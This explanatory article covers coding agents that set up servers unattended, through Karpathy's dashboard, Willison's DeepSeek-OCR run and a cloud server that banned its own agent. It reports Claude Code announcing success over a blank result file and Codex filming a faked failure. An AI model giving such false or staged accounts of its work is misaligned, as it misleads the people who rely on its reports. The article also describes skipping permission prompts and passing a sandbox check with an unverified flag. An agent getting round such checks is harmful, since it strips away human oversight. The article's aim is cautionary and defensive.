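# Coding agents that set up machines, scripts and monitoring services unattended

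## What a coding agent does when it sets up a machine

A coding agent is a language model working in a loop with a program that executes the commands the model writes, edits files and returns the results as text. Programmers first used such agents to write and correct code. In 2025 and 2026 people also began to give them the work of a system administrator, which means logging in to a computer or renting one, installing software, setting up programs that restart after a reboot, and reporting when everything works. Often the person types one paragraph of instructions and leaves until the agent reports back.

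### The loop and the shell

The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and limits. A run begins when the scaffold sends the model the person's instruction and a description of the available tools. The model replies with text that includes a command, such as one that lists the machine's graphics cards. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output, including any error messages, to the transcript. It then sends the longer transcript back, and the model writes the next command. The loop ends when the model writes a message without a command, which is the final report.

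So the model's only information about the machine is printed text. It can respond to a clear error from a failed installation, but it has very little to work with when a program starts, prints nothing and does nothing useful. The final report comes from the same loop as every other message, and no step in the loop checks it against the actual state of the machine. An agent can therefore report that the job is done when the required result is absent, which is called false completion.

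Models can take in only a limited amount of transcript at once, so written notes are important on long jobs. According to Stratechery, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes extensive notes in plain-text Markdown files and reads them later.

The agent's tools can be very simple. A shell is the text interface through which typed commands control an operating system, and administrators do nearly all their work on servers through one. SSH, the standard encrypted way to run commands on another machine, sends a command across the network and returns its output as text, so a remote command looks almost the same to the agent as a local one. An agent on a laptop can install a program on one computer, copy a file to a second and query a third, all in one loop and without any agent software on the other machines. In practice, its keys and passwords determine what it can work on.

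A virtual machine (VM) is a complete computer simulated in software, with its own operating system; one command creates it and another deletes it. A container is an isolated set of processes and files. It is lighter than a VM because it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A service is a program that the operating system keeps running in the background and restarts after a failure or reboot. On Linux, systemd usually does this. A scheduled job runs at set times, such as a backup every night. A health check automatically tests whether a service is working, not just whether it has started, for instance by requesting a page and inspecting the response. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a machine or account, and its scope is the set of actions and resources it permits.

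### Karpathy's camera dashboard

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, described a short example of such a job on X on 25 February 2026. The fullest text of his instruction is in gu-log's *Programming is Becoming Unrecognizable*, a blog post that adds an AI agent's commentary. Karpathy wanted a dashboard to analyse video from his home cameras, using a vision model on his DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer from Nvidia. He gave the agent the machine's local address, a username and a password. He asked for SSH keys, the model server vLLM, the vision model Qwen3-VL with a benchmark of its speed, an endpoint that accepts video, a simple web page, tests of everything, and systemd to run it. He ended by telling the agent to "record memory notes for yourself and write up a markdown report for me."

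The stages below are Karpathy's. The conditions beside them are the ones a careful administrator would check before moving on.

| Stage | What must be true at the end |
|---|---|
| Log in | The agent has a working shell on the Spark, under the intended account |
| Set up SSH keys | A fresh connection succeeds with the key and asks for no password |
| Install vLLM | The installed version matches the graphics hardware, and the server starts and accepts requests |
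| Download and benchmark the model | The files are complete, the model fits in memory with room to spare, and the speeds come from real requests |
| Build the video endpoint | A request containing a clip returns a description that fits the clip |
| Build the dashboard | The page opens from another device at home and shows current results |
| Test everything | A clip passes through the whole chain, from the video source to the page |
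| Run it under systemd | All parts come back after a reboot with nobody logged in, and after a crash |
| Write notes and report | A later session can resume from the notes, and the report matches the machine |

Several of these conditions can fail while every command appears to succeed. A model server may need minutes to load its files, and its process can show as running long before it can answer a request, or even if it never answers one. vLLM (2026) recommends measuring, on this same computer, how full the cache of already processed text is, how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) have gone in and out, and how long the first token of an answer takes. The server publishes these figures itself, so an agent can read them with one command. If the token counter stays at zero after a test request, the agent can tell that something has failed even though the server's status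 is "running".

In *Entries for June 27, 2026* (2026), a DGX Spark owner complains that the whole machine hangs when an agent accidentally loads too many models into memory, which is a risk during the benchmark stage. On most computers, one would hope for an out-of-memory error that stops the program. The owner also tried a cgroup, a kernel feature that caps the memory of a group of processes, but it did not help. A hang is especially bad for an agent working over SSH, because the agent receives no error and may be unable to restart the machine.

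Karpathy wrote that the agent worked for about 30 minutes without any input from him. It hit several problems, researched solutions online, fixed them and came back with the report. He said the same project would have taken a weekend three months earlier.

This account comes from a single post by Karpathy, who published no transcript of the run, so outsiders cannot tell which problems came up, how the agent got past them, or whether the dashboard still worked after its first reboot. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* relays the story from his post and is not independent evidence. The account is still useful because Karpathy is well placed to judge whether a model server works. But readers cannot infer a success rate from it, since he picked one run to illustrate a point and did not say how many similar jobs had gone badly.

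In the opening of his post, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces, Karpathy says there are "a number of asterisks" to the claim that coding agents started working in December 2025. The Decoder quotes him as saying that agents still need "high-level direction, judgement, taste, oversight, iteration, and hints and ideas." They do best on well-specified tasks whose results someone can test. When a reader asked how beginners fare, Karpathy replied that using an agent is delegation, and that people go faster when they are explicit and understand what the agent is doing for them.

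In his camera instruction, Karpathy specified the server software, the model, the service manager and the order of work, so he had made most of the design decisions before the agent ran its first command. A request for only "something that watches my cameras" would leave the agent a harder job, and his story doesn't show whether an agent could do it.

### What changed between October and February

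Four months earlier, Karpathy had sounded sceptical about agents. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that their remaining problems were tractable but difficult, and that "it just feels like a decade to me." Asked to imagine an agent as an employee or intern, he said he didn't use one that way because "they just don't work," a remark Willison quotes. He had also found Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, "net unhelpful" on nanochat, his compact project for training a small chat model from scratch.

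The Decoder presents February as a fundamental change in Karpathy's opinion and ties it to the models released that winter. His opinion did change, but his two statements are partly about different things. The intern he imagined had to remember what people told it and keep learning on the job. Willison objected at the time that coding agents good at "running tools in the loop" had already arrived, whatever one thought about replacing employees. Karpathy's complaint about nanochat concerned unusual code, which the models kept misreading because it departed from the typical ways of doing things. In the same interview he said that agents were very good at boilerplate, code that appears all over the internet. Installing a popular open-source server and writing a systemd file are much closer to boilerplate than nanochat was.

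Karpathy doesn't report trying the dashboard job in October, so the size of the December jump is his impression. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5* reprints a reply from a user named Lewis, who said, without giving measurements, that capability was exactly the same as two months before and only attention had changed. Another user, Teortaxes, also gave no measurements but answered that friction had changed, and that agents that had felt like a proof of concept now felt like solid junior colleagues.

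Karpathy said on a podcast in March that in December he had gone from writing 80% of his code himself to delegating 80% of it, and that he had hardly typed a line since (Fortune, 2026). By April, his examples of a single delegated unit of work included "set up this service". *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), which a language model generated from one of his talks and which he read before posting, gives that example and also describes a new form of installer. The makers of OpenClaw, an agent program that people run on their own machines, distributed a block of instructions to paste into an agent, which then inspects the computer and adapts the installation to it. These instructions are less precise than a conventional install script, which has to anticipate every platform, but they work better in unexpected conditions.

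Another example in the same summary is MenuGen, a small web application Karpathy built to illustrate restaurant menus. He found the code easy compared with connecting hosting, user accounts, payments, domain settings and secret keys. He uses it as a test for the future, when someone should be able to say "build MenuGen" and have an agent deploy all of it without any manual clicking.

### Three meanings of "without intervention"

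People who say that an agent finished a job without intervention may mean that nobody approved its individual steps, that nobody gave it hints, or that nobody checked the result. A run can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, a person may approve forty commands without giving any hints, or may let every command run without approval but tell the agent which version of a library to install when it gets stuck. In the second case, the agent did not succeed on its own. In the strict sense, an unattended run has neither approvals nor corrections between the instruction and the final report.

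Karpathy's statement that he touched nothing means he gave the agent no approvals or hints. It doesn't show how closely he inspected the result. In the same thread he described a programmer's new job as managing and reviewing agents' work, so he was not recommending that people skip the inspection.

Skipping it is risky even when the agent supplies evidence. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the engineer Dan Luu describes receiving a video from Codex that appeared to show a feature working before a code change and failing after it. Something felt wrong, so he tried to reproduce the fault by hand and could not. Codex had filmed a fake failure in an artificial browser environment it had built. A screenshot of a working dashboard would be no harder to fake, so the conditions in the table are about the machine, not the agent's report.

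An article for O'Reilly describes how its author left an agent on a rented graphics processor overnight to improve a model's training script. Nobody approved or corrected anything during the night. By morning the agent had run 40 experiments, improved the target measure by 5.9% and cut memory use from 44 GB to 17 GB. It had also lost four hours, half the working night, to a bug that a linter, an automatic code-tidying tool, had introduced. The agent never flagged the problem, and the author found it only by reading the logs after the numbers stopped improving.

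### Permission prompts and how people skip them

A permission prompt pauses the agent to ask a person to allow a particular command or edit. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's Manual mode prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Setting up a machine consists almost entirely of such actions, so somebody has to stay at the keyboard. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) acknowledges that under the default prompts of the time, a user could not start a large task and walk away.

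Users who want to leave Claude Code unattended can use the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` setting, which runs most commands without asking for approval. Deleting the root of the filesystem or the home directory with the standard `rm` command still triggers a prompt. That check looks only for `rm` and `rmdir`, so other commands can still delete those folders. In recent versions, a terminal prompt left unanswered for two minutes counts as a refusal, so an unattended session can continue. Anthropic tells users to run this mode only in isolated environments such as containers and VMs. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code also won't start in this mode under the root (administrator) account unless it detects a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can reach. That rule applies only to the account that launches the program, so an agent with an administrator's password for another machine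 can still log in there over SSH.

People who skip approval prompts may give up less protection than one might expect. In an engineering post, Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of prompts and describes the resulting fatigue as a reason people look for ways around them. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the accepted commands were harmful, and most may have been fine. But someone who accepts 93% of prompts is probably not studying each command, so human approval of every step is a weaker assurance than it sounds.

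Anthropic's middle option is auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews risky actions instead of the user. The company announced it on 24 March 2026 and opened it to all users on 10 July. According to a change log kept by the software vendor Morph, *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026), it became the default for interactive sessions on every plan on 28 September. Karpathy's post came a month before the announcement, so if he used Claude Code for the dashboard, he must have switched the prompts off or approved types of command in advance.

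### Why this differs from editing code

By default, auto mode allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the project's own folder without review. Its classifier blocks the following actions unless the user has clearly authorised them: downloading a script and executing it in one step, changing domain records or encryption certificates, deploying to production, opening a tunnel that exposes a local service to the internet, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. A programmer fixing a function rarely needs to do these things, but they are routine when setting up servers. Plenty of software, for example, has a download-and-execute line as its official installation method.

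Mistakes in code are easy to undo because code usually does nothing until someone runs it, and because version control keeps the earlier copies. A bad edit shows up as a list of changed lines, and one command restores the old state. In a November 2025 passage that Willison quotes, Karpathy wrote that a model can practise a task well only if the environment can be reset, many attempts are practical, and an automatic process can score them. A disposable VM meets the first condition, but a home computer that already stores someone's files and runs other programs generally does not, and a production database certainly does not. Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction. He calls code-writing mostly harmless in practice but warns readers never to let an agent near Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from text files, because it might wipe out the entire database. He also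 advises making backups first.

Even a successful set-up leaves things behind that a review of the code would miss. The password remains in the text Karpathy sent to the agent, and a new key gives access to the Spark until somebody removes it. A server that accepts video listens on the home network and starts again after every reboot. None of this is a fault, since he asked for it, but a mistake in any of these places would also persist after the agent had finished, and systemd would restart the faulty service each time it failed.

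## Running a new model on unfamiliar hardware: a 39-minute run with two rescues

Karpathy published no log of his dashboard run, but Willison (2025) published one for a smaller job he ran on the same type of computer four months earlier. On 20 October 2025, Willison asked Claude Code to get DeepSeek-OCR working on his Nvidia Spark. OCR, or optical character recognition, turns a picture of text into text that a computer can search and edit. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released the model the day before, so the language model inside Claude Code could not have learned about it in training. Willison also shared his prompts, the agent's notes and the files it produced. The agent finished the job, but he had to step in once when it gave up and once when it reported success but the result file was blank.

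### The container and the instruction

Willison connected from his Mac to the Spark over SSH and started a container from one of Nvidia's images, which included developer tools for CUDA 13.0, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on graphics chips. The container could use the graphics chip and could read, but not change, the host's CUDA folder. He installed Claude Code in the container and ran it as root with permission prompts off. To pass Claude Code's sandbox check, he typed `IS_SANDBOX=1` in front of the command, which the check accepted without verifying that he was using a sandbox. The container did isolate files, so the agent could wreck the container without touching the rest of the Spark's disk. His command did not restrict network access, which the agent needed for its downloads.

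He writes that if he had had to approve every command, he would have quit the project within a few minutes.

In his first prompt, he told the agent to create a folder and work only inside it. He then described the actual job in a long prompt, with links to DeepSeek's code and to the model's files on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. He also told the agent that it was in a container on an Nvidia device with an ARM processor, and that it should first research whether the job was possible there. Mentioning ARM was useful because most desktop computers and servers have a different type of processor, and software compiled for one type does not run directly on the other.

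Willison also asked for scripts to set up and run the model, a final README file explaining the project, and a notes file that the agent should add to but never rewrite. This last rule is a simple safeguard, because an agent that rewrites its notes can delete its failed attempts, and the next person to try the job may need them. He supplied a picture of a *Financial Times* article as a test image.

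The instruction had one gap, which is much easier to spot afterwards. It told the agent to run the model on the image but did not describe a good result or require a file containing the article's text.

### The wrong version of PyTorch

Willison sent his first prompt at 15:31:07 UTC. He probably sent the long prompt at about 15:34, because he says the agent worked for 13 minutes before it gave up, and the message in which it gave up is timestamped 15:47:06.

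The obstacle was PyTorch, the library that DeepSeek-OCR uses to run its calculations on the graphics chip. The chip runs small compiled programs called kernels, and a kernel compiled for an older generation of chip often won't run on a newer one. Most people install PyTorch as a "wheel", a ready-built package with kernels for a fixed list of chip generations. The newest generation on the list for PyTorch 2.5.1 was the one Nvidia numbers 9.0, but the Spark's chip, the GB10, is number 12.1. PyTorch 2.5.1 therefore had no kernels the chip could run, and the attempt ended in an error reporting this.

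The agent also reported that DeepSeek's code explicitly sent work to the graphics chip, so the model could not run on the slower main processor unless somebody changed the code. The finished folder contains two scripts with "cpu" in their names, which suggests that the agent tried to run it there anyway.

This diagnosis of PyTorch 2.5.1 was all correct, but the agent mistakenly treated the version as fixed. Willison's instruction didn't require that version.

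### What the hint supplied

Willison asked whether a different version of PyTorch might have CUDA wheels for this platform, and whether the agent had checked which versions did. The agent then fetched the public list of PyTorch wheels and filtered it for ARM in a single command. It found that PyTorch 2.9.0 had ARM wheels for CUDA 13.0, the version in the container.

After installation, PyTorch printed a warning that it supported chips only up to 12.0. The agent went ahead anyway. This time that was the right decision, because Nvidia generally keeps kernels compatible within a major generation, so code for 12.0 can run on a 12.1 chip. The log entry Willison links to for the first working run is timestamped 15:50:56, less than four minutes after the agent had given up.

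The missing information was on a public web page that the agent could fetch with one command. Willison calls his message encouragement, but it also named the thing to change and implied that a suitable package probably existed. He was confident of this from his earlier experiments with the Spark, and he lists his own knowledge among the key reasons the project succeeded.

He did not try a bare "keep going" first, so nobody can tell whether the agent lacked persistence or lacked an idea. The difference matters for unattended runs because a scaffold can easily send an automatic message to try again, but it can't so easily supply a week's experience with a new chip.

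If nobody had answered at 15:47, the job would have ended without a working model. But the agent would still have honestly reported the error and its cause in its last message, and a person coming home in the evening could have continued from there.

### A blank file reported as a result

The model did read the article, and its terminal output began with the headline, "The perils of vibe coding", and gave coordinates for each piece of text on the page. The agent then reported success and pointed Willison to a file named `result.mmd`, which contained only whitespace. At 15:58:26 he told the agent this, and that the other output, a picture with boxes drawn around the text, was good.

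According to Willison, the recognition had worked but the text had not been saved properly. The agent suspected the prompt it had given to DeepSeek-OCR. That prompt had selected a "grounding" mode, which concentrates on locating text. The model's documentation listed other modes, and the agent tried them all. By the agent's own figures, plain transcription produced clean text in 24 seconds, while grounding took 58.

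This gave Willison readable files, but his post does not show that anyone found out why the first file was blank when the text had appeared in the terminal. The blank file is apparently still in the published folder with the good versions, since his link to it leads there.

An agent that relies on exit codes would have missed this failure. An exit code is a number a program returns when it ends, and zero conventionally means no error occurred. A script that runs the model, writes a file and finishes normally returns zero whether the file contains an article or a few blank lines, unless its programmer added a test of the contents. The table shows how some common checks would have turned out.

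| Check | Outcome with the whitespace file |
|---|---|
| The script returned exit code zero | Passes, if the script finished normally |
| The file exists | Passes |
| The file is larger than zero bytes | Passes, because spaces and line breaks take up space |
| The file contains at least one visible character | Fails |
| The file contains the article's headline | Fails |
| Several known sentences appear in the right order | Fails, and would also catch garbled or jumbled text |

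The agent already had the headline in its transcript, so it could have searched the file for that headline with one short command using `grep`, the standard search tool. `grep` returns a non-zero exit code when it finds no match. Exit codes are good evidence when they come from a test of the result rather than from the program that produced it. Willison could also have included this test in his instruction, which would have given the agent a concrete condition to meet before it reported back.

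Results from the same type of chip show that software can pass the weaker kind of check and still be wrong. In *Does the code compile?*, Ivanov (2026) gave five openly downloadable models six programming tasks, five times each, and checked the answers with compilers and hidden tests. Of 150 programs, 122 compiled, and 11 of those failed their tests. These were single answers to coding questions, with no agent and no machine to set up, so the rate does not carry over to jobs like Willison's. When Ivanov later enlarged the set, he also had to repair faulty tests for two tasks, one of which contradicted its own prompt.

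For a user who is away from the keyboard, the blank file is a worse failure than the agent giving up, because an agent that gives up tells the user that the job is unfinished. Here the agent would have announced success in its final report, and the picture with the boxes would have seemed to confirm it. If a nightly job had then added such files to a searchable archive, the owner might not have noticed until they searched for an article and found nothing.

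### How much work was left for Willison

The agent sent its final message at 16:10:03, just under 39 minutes after the first prompt. Willison estimates that he was actively involved for 5 to 10 of those minutes and spent the rest on breakfast and other things. That is plausible for a handful of short messages and some reading. Neither figure includes the time he spent creating the container, installing Claude Code and logging in, or the earlier experiments that gave him the hint.

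He also monitored the run by attaching his code editor to the container and watching the agent add to the notes file. He supervised the agent without approving its actions, and this is probably one reason it had an answer within four minutes of giving up. If he had gone out for the day, he would have had just as little work to do, but the job would have waited until he returned.

Willison counts four prompts, one long and three very short, but his post shows five: the one about the folder, the long instruction, the question about PyTorch, the complaint about the blank file, and a request to zip the results. Perhaps he left out the first or the last, since neither got the agent out of trouble. The number of corrections better measures how far the agent could work alone, and there were two whether the total is four or five.

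He admits that the agent wrote so much that he did not review all of it, and he thought there "may well be all sorts of errors in there." He had asked for a notes file and a README, but the top level of the finished folder has eight documents, including `README_SUCCESS.md`, `FINAL_SUMMARY.md` and `SOLUTION.md`, and five Python scripts whose names all begin with `run_ocr`. Anyone who returns to the folder in six months will have to work out which of these files is current.

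Some of the contents are less solid than they look. One table has star ratings for text quality but no explanation of the scale. Another is headed "Performance Benchmarks" but covers only one image. It lists 2257 tokens for the plain mode and "2257 + boxes" for the grounding mode, and the second entry is clearly not a measurement.

*DeepSeek-OCR on NVIDIA GB10 (ARM64 + CUDA 13.0)*, a short summary Willison (2025) published the same day, credits the project with "validated multi-column accuracy" but doesn't explain who validated it or how. Given what he admits about his review, that phrase deserves little weight.

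Willison considers it indisputable that the agent ran the model and left notes good enough for him to do it again. The recognised text is strong evidence that the model ran. His claim about the notes is a prediction, and he does not report testing it by running the set-up script in a fresh container. Still, given his past failures to get PyTorch software working, it is fair of him to call the morning a huge win.

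### What had changed by November 2026

Willison dates reliable coding agents from a month after this run. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) writes that the models of November 2025 took them from "often make mistakes" to being dependable enough for daily use. According to *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, was the first model he had used in Claude Code whose default result was generally right. Until then, he had to correct Claude Code too often to use it every day. The DeepSeek run, which needed two corrections in under 40 minutes, fits that description well.

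In the same post, written on the anniversary of that release, he calls a later group of models "Fable class", after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 of June 2026. He writes that one of these models can solve a problem by brute force if it has a clear goal and the necessary tools. He had also used the phrase "brute force" in the title of his DeepSeek post, but the agent in that October 2025 run stalled after 13 minutes.

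The agents in Willison's newer examples are much more persistent. When he asked Fable to help with a display glitch in the Safari browser, it built its own screenshot method and logging server on his computer. Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.2, with access to five microphones, traced a mysterious beep in a room full of boxes to within about 40 cm. Neither job involved installing software that had to keep running, and Willison chose both because they went well.

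Other reports from 2026 describe far longer runs. According to One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots*, the research group Epoch had Opus 4.7 work alone for 14 hours on a software package that would take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. The newsletter's author had Fable work for 9 hours on his own complex projects. An agent that works for 14 hours is less likely to stop at the first unsupported chip, but the length of a run is not evidence that its output files contain anything.

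Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of Willison's job with a 2026 agent. Karpathy's dashboard is the closest case, but without a log, readers can't compare the problems his agent solved with Willison's PyTorch problem.

A repeat today would also be an easier test, because the hardware is no longer unfamiliar and the documentation would account for part of an agent's success. Less than three weeks after the DeepSeek run, Willison had written up how to run Codex with a model hosted on the Spark. NVIDIA's *CLI 编程智能体*, a Chinese-language guide to command-line coding agents on the same machine, dates from April 2026. It gives an estimated total set-up time of 15 to 25 minutes, shows the expected output after nearly every step, and lists common errors and their fixes. It uses Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models, so the reader never has to choose a version of PyTorch, though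 the step that sends the model a test prompt is optional.

Even one repeat would not settle much. In Ivanov's first round, the model gpt-oss-120b solved all six tasks and looked like the clear winner. Over five rounds, it solved one of those tasks only once, and the model that had come second proved the most reliable. Willison's agent might have found PyTorch 2.9.0 without help in another run, or missed it every time.

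## Renting and securing a cloud server: the agent that locked itself out

Willison's agent ran inside the container it was setting up, so it was unlikely to cut itself off. An agent that runs on a laptop and sets up a rented server works over an SSH connection, and some of its commands change the rules for that connection. If it gets one wrong, it may be unable to log in again to fix it. This happened to Claude Code in December 2025, when it was securing a server for a developer who writes as mgranda.

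mgranda described the job that month in a post on granda.org. Through the programming interface of Vultr, a hosting company, Claude Code created a server with 8 processor cores and 32 GB of memory. It restricted SSH to a private network, added firewalls and a program called fail2ban, installed development tools, and wrote scripts to start and stop the server. When it tested its own security settings, fail2ban banned its address. The agent then logged in by another route and lifted the ban.

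A month later, mgranda (2026) wrote in *Claude Code On-the-Go* that the set-up had taken one Claude Code session. The owner had given the agent a key to the Vultr account and access to GitHub's command-line tool, and asked it for a secure development VM. By the time of the post, mgranda was running six agents on such a server from a phone. Both posts are self-reported, but the later one is at least some evidence that the set-up lasted.

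### What the agent built

The private network uses software from Tailscale. Once a person installs it on each device and signs in, the devices form a "tailnet", in which each has its own address beginning with 100. The software encrypts traffic between them, and devices outside the tailnet can't reach those addresses.

mgranda's server does not accept SSH connections on its public address. Vultr's firewall, which runs outside the server, blocks everything except the traffic Tailscale needs, and nftables, a firewall inside Linux, backs it up. The last layer is fail2ban. According to Fail2Ban's documentation, the program scans log files for failed logins and adds firewall rules that reject new connections from the offending address for a set time.

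Each layer can also shut out the owner:

| Layer | What it stops | How it can shut out the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Vultr's firewall | Internet traffic before it reaches the server | A wrong rule, which the owner can correct from the Vultr account |
| nftables | Traffic that gets past Vultr's firewall | A wrong rule, which someone must correct from inside the server |
| Tailscale | Connections from devices outside the tailnet | An expired sign-in, a changed access policy or a stopped program |
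| SSH settings | Logins as root, or with a password | Turning off passwords before a key works |
| fail2ban | Repeated failed logins | Failed logins from the owner's own address |

An agent should also check for existing firewall rules. On Vultr's servers, ufw, a simpler tool for managing the Linux firewall, is already active, according to the company's *how to configure ufw firewall*.

On this server, fail2ban adds little protection. It mainly blocks strangers who guess passwords over the internet, but here only devices in the owner's tailnet can reach SSH, so those are the only ones it can ban. It might slow an intruder who had taken over one of them, but it is much more likely to lock out the owner or the owner's agent.

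The start script switches the server on, waits for Tailscale and connects, and the stop script halts the server. The server costs $0.29 an hour, or about $209 for 30 days of continuous use. mgranda reports paying only while working, but some hosting companies charge for a halted server until the customer deletes it, so anyone copying the scripts may want to check the bill.

mgranda lets the agents work without permission prompts because the VM is disposable, has no access to production systems and has a bounded daily cost. That is mostly sensible, but the cost limit covers only this one server, and an agent that still had the Vultr key could probably rent more. The VM is also less isolated than it sounds. By default, Tailscale's policy allows network connections between all devices in a tailnet, so the six agents may be able to reach services on the owner's laptop unless the owner has changed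 the policy.

### A security test that triggered a ban

The agent caused the ban by testing whether the server refused root logins. The test was a good idea because a changed line in the SSH settings has no effect until the SSH server reloads them, and a line in another file can override it. A login attempt shows whether the server refuses root.

However, a refused login leaves the same log entry whoever attempts it. The standard fail2ban filter for SSH includes a pattern for refused root logins, so the server counted a refusal as an offence even though it showed that the security settings were working. The limit on failures is configurable. In the example in *fail2ban debian openssh*, five failures within ten minutes lead to a one-hour ban, and failed keys count as well as failed passwords. Under those settings, an agent that tries to log in as root with a password and then a key, and repeats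 both, is one failure short of a ban.

The agent's only sign of the ban is an error message. In the demonstration in Akamai's *Using Fail2Ban for SSH Brute-force Protection*, the login program prints "Permission denied" for the wrong passwords and "Connection refused" once the ban is in force. A firewall that silently discards traffic produces a time-out instead. These messages mean quite different things for the agent's test:

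| Message | Usual cause | Is it evidence that root login is off? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | The SSH server answered and rejected the login | Yes, if the password or key was one that root would otherwise accept |
| Connection refused | A ban, or no SSH server on that port | No |
| Operation timed out | A firewall discards the traffic, or the server is off | No |

A test that checks only whether root fails to log in would pass in all three cases, even if nobody could log in. The agent should therefore check at the same time that an ordinary account can log in. It can also run `sshd -T`, which prints the settings the SSH server would load from its files and causes no failed logins.

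### Why Tailscale SSH still worked

The agent's other route was Tailscale SSH, an optional feature that adds its own SSH server. When it is on, Tailscale handles connections to port 22, the standard SSH port, on the server's tailnet address, and checks the caller's tailnet identity instead of asking for a key or password. The ordinary SSH server keeps its own settings and still handles connections on other addresses and ports. In mgranda's later post, for example, the phone reaches it on port 47892 at the tailnet address. As *tailscale ssh* points out, one server can accept a user whom the other rejects.

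That is why the agent could still log in with Tailscale SSH. The ban blocked only one of the two servers, although it was a firewall rule and might have been expected to block both. The reason depends on which address fail2ban had banned.

If the agent had tested root login over the public internet, fail2ban would have banned its public address. That ban would not match a Tailscale SSH connection, which arrives from the agent's tailnet address. The encrypted packets carrying the connection may still come from the banned address, but the default ban in fail2ban's manual applies only to particular ports, normally those of the service under attack. Tailscale can also send traffic through relays if a firewall blocks the direct path, according to *vps hardening*.

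If the agent had tested over the tailnet, fail2ban would have banned the same 100.x address that the agent used to get back in. The ban would not have blocked SSH over the tailnet, because the Linux kernel's firewall enforces it and those packets never reach that firewall. Tailscale's program decrypts the incoming packets, picks out those for port 22 and answers them itself.

Once logged in, an administrator can remove a ban with one `fail2ban-client` command, but it is better to prevent the ban. The `ignoreip` setting lists addresses that fail2ban must never ban. According to the fail2ban manual, the list can include whole ranges, so the agent could have added the tailnet before testing anything.

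Another setting could have stopped the agent's recovery. Tailscale's default policy puts SSH connections to a user's own devices in "check mode", which requires the user to sign in again through a browser. A sign-in normally lasts 12 hours. If it had expired overnight, an agent that needed Tailscale SSH would have had to wait for its owner.

### Without the other route

If Tailscale SSH had been off, the agent would probably have had to wait an hour for fail2ban to lift the ban automatically, given the setting above. A person could have got in sooner from another device, because the ban covered only one address. Hosting companies also commonly offer a console that works like a screen and keyboard attached to the server and doesn't depend on SSH, but using it usually takes a person with a browser and a working password.

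An unattended agent with the Vultr key could also delete the server and start again. That is reasonable for a new, empty machine that costs $0.29 an hour, but on a server that already holds someone's work, it would permanently erase that work to avoid a one-hour wait.

A wrong firewall rule or SSH setting is worse than a ban because it does not expire. Suppose the agent closes port 22 to the internet before installing Tailscale. The command succeeds, but the agent's next connection times out. It can't connect through Tailscale, which isn't installed yet, so it can't send the server a command to reopen the port.

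### A safe order for changing remote access

Tailscale's *Use ufw to lock down an Ubuntu server* has the reader install Tailscale, log out, log in again through the tailnet address, and only then close port 22. The reader then tests both addresses, and the public one should fail. The guide does not include an automatic rollback, a job that restores the old settings if nobody cancels it. A person at a keyboard can manage without one, but for an unattended agent it is probably the most valuable step. A fuller procedure for an agent looks like this:

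1. Open the new route while the old one still works, and exempt the agent's address from fail2ban.
2. Log in through the new route from a different machine. If the change will turn off passwords, log in with the key first. Mastodon's *Preparing your machine* warns that skipping this check will lock the administrator out.
3. Keep a session open on the old route.
4. Save the current firewall rules and SSH settings on the server. Schedule a job there that restores them in ten minutes.
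5. Make the change. Run `sshd -t`, which checks the SSH settings for errors, before reloading them.
6. Open a new connection through the new route and confirm that an ordinary user can log in and run an administrator's command.
7. Close the old route and connect through the new one again.
8. Cancel the rollback only after that connection succeeds.
9. Reboot the server and test once more.

The rollback has to run on the server itself because a locked-out agent can't send the server commands. If the agent loses contact in step 5 or 7, it only has to wait ten minutes and try the old route again.

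Step 3 is easy for a person with two terminal windows, but an agent can easily miss it. An agent often opens a new SSH connection for each command and closes it when the command ends, so it has no old session unless it keeps one open. In *Services and SSH*, Copes recommends keeping a session open through the public address or the console, because switching on Tailscale SSH can freeze existing connections to the tailnet address.

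The reboot in step 9 reveals mistakes that no earlier test can find. In *Restricting SSH connections to devices within a Tailscale network*, Willison (2020) describes configuring his SSH server to listen only on its tailnet address. He later added a warning that after a reboot, SSH might start before that address exists. A server set up this way could pass every test on the day and be unreachable after its next restart. mgranda regularly stops and starts the server, which repeats this test.

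Even a correct set-up can lock the owner out later, because Tailscale requires devices to sign in again periodically. Its guide suggests turning this requirement off for a trusted server, or knowing how to get in through the hosting company's console. An agent should mention the requirement in its final report, since the lockout may happen long after the run.

### A lab that gives the agent finished scripts

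*Provision a new machine with Claude Code*, from the CEMRG group at Imperial College London, leaves much less for the agent to invent. A person installs Claude Code on a new lab workstation and pastes in a prepared prompt that links to a runbook, a written procedure for setting up the machine. The agent reads it, checks the hardware and asks for the machine's name, its users, the disks to combine into shared storage and any graphics cards to disable. It writes the answers into a configuration file and runs seven prepared scripts.

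After each script, the agent summarises the result and waits for confirmation. It must also stop before any reboot, and before installing or removing software that the runbook does not specify. One script creates the users' first passwords. The agent shows them to the person, who sends them out privately, so the passwords end up in the agent's transcript, though each user must choose a new one at first login.

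CEMRG estimates that model usage costs $1 to $3 per session, depending on how much the person and the agent go back and forth. This is about the price of three to ten hours of mgranda's server. The estimate excludes the person's time, which could be considerable with so many pauses, and the work of writing the scripts. The page gives instructions rather than a record of actual runs, and it has no count of successful installations.

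The agent runs on the workstation, so losing the SSH connection does not cut it off. CEMRG advises starting it in tmux, a program that keeps a terminal session alive after the user disconnects. But an agent inside the machine can't tell whether anyone can still get in from outside. *SSH Access Through Tailscale Behind a Cloud Firewall* requires external tests for this reason. The lab's scripts leave both password and key logins on, which avoids the riskiest change. An administrator turns passwords off later, after the others have added their keys.

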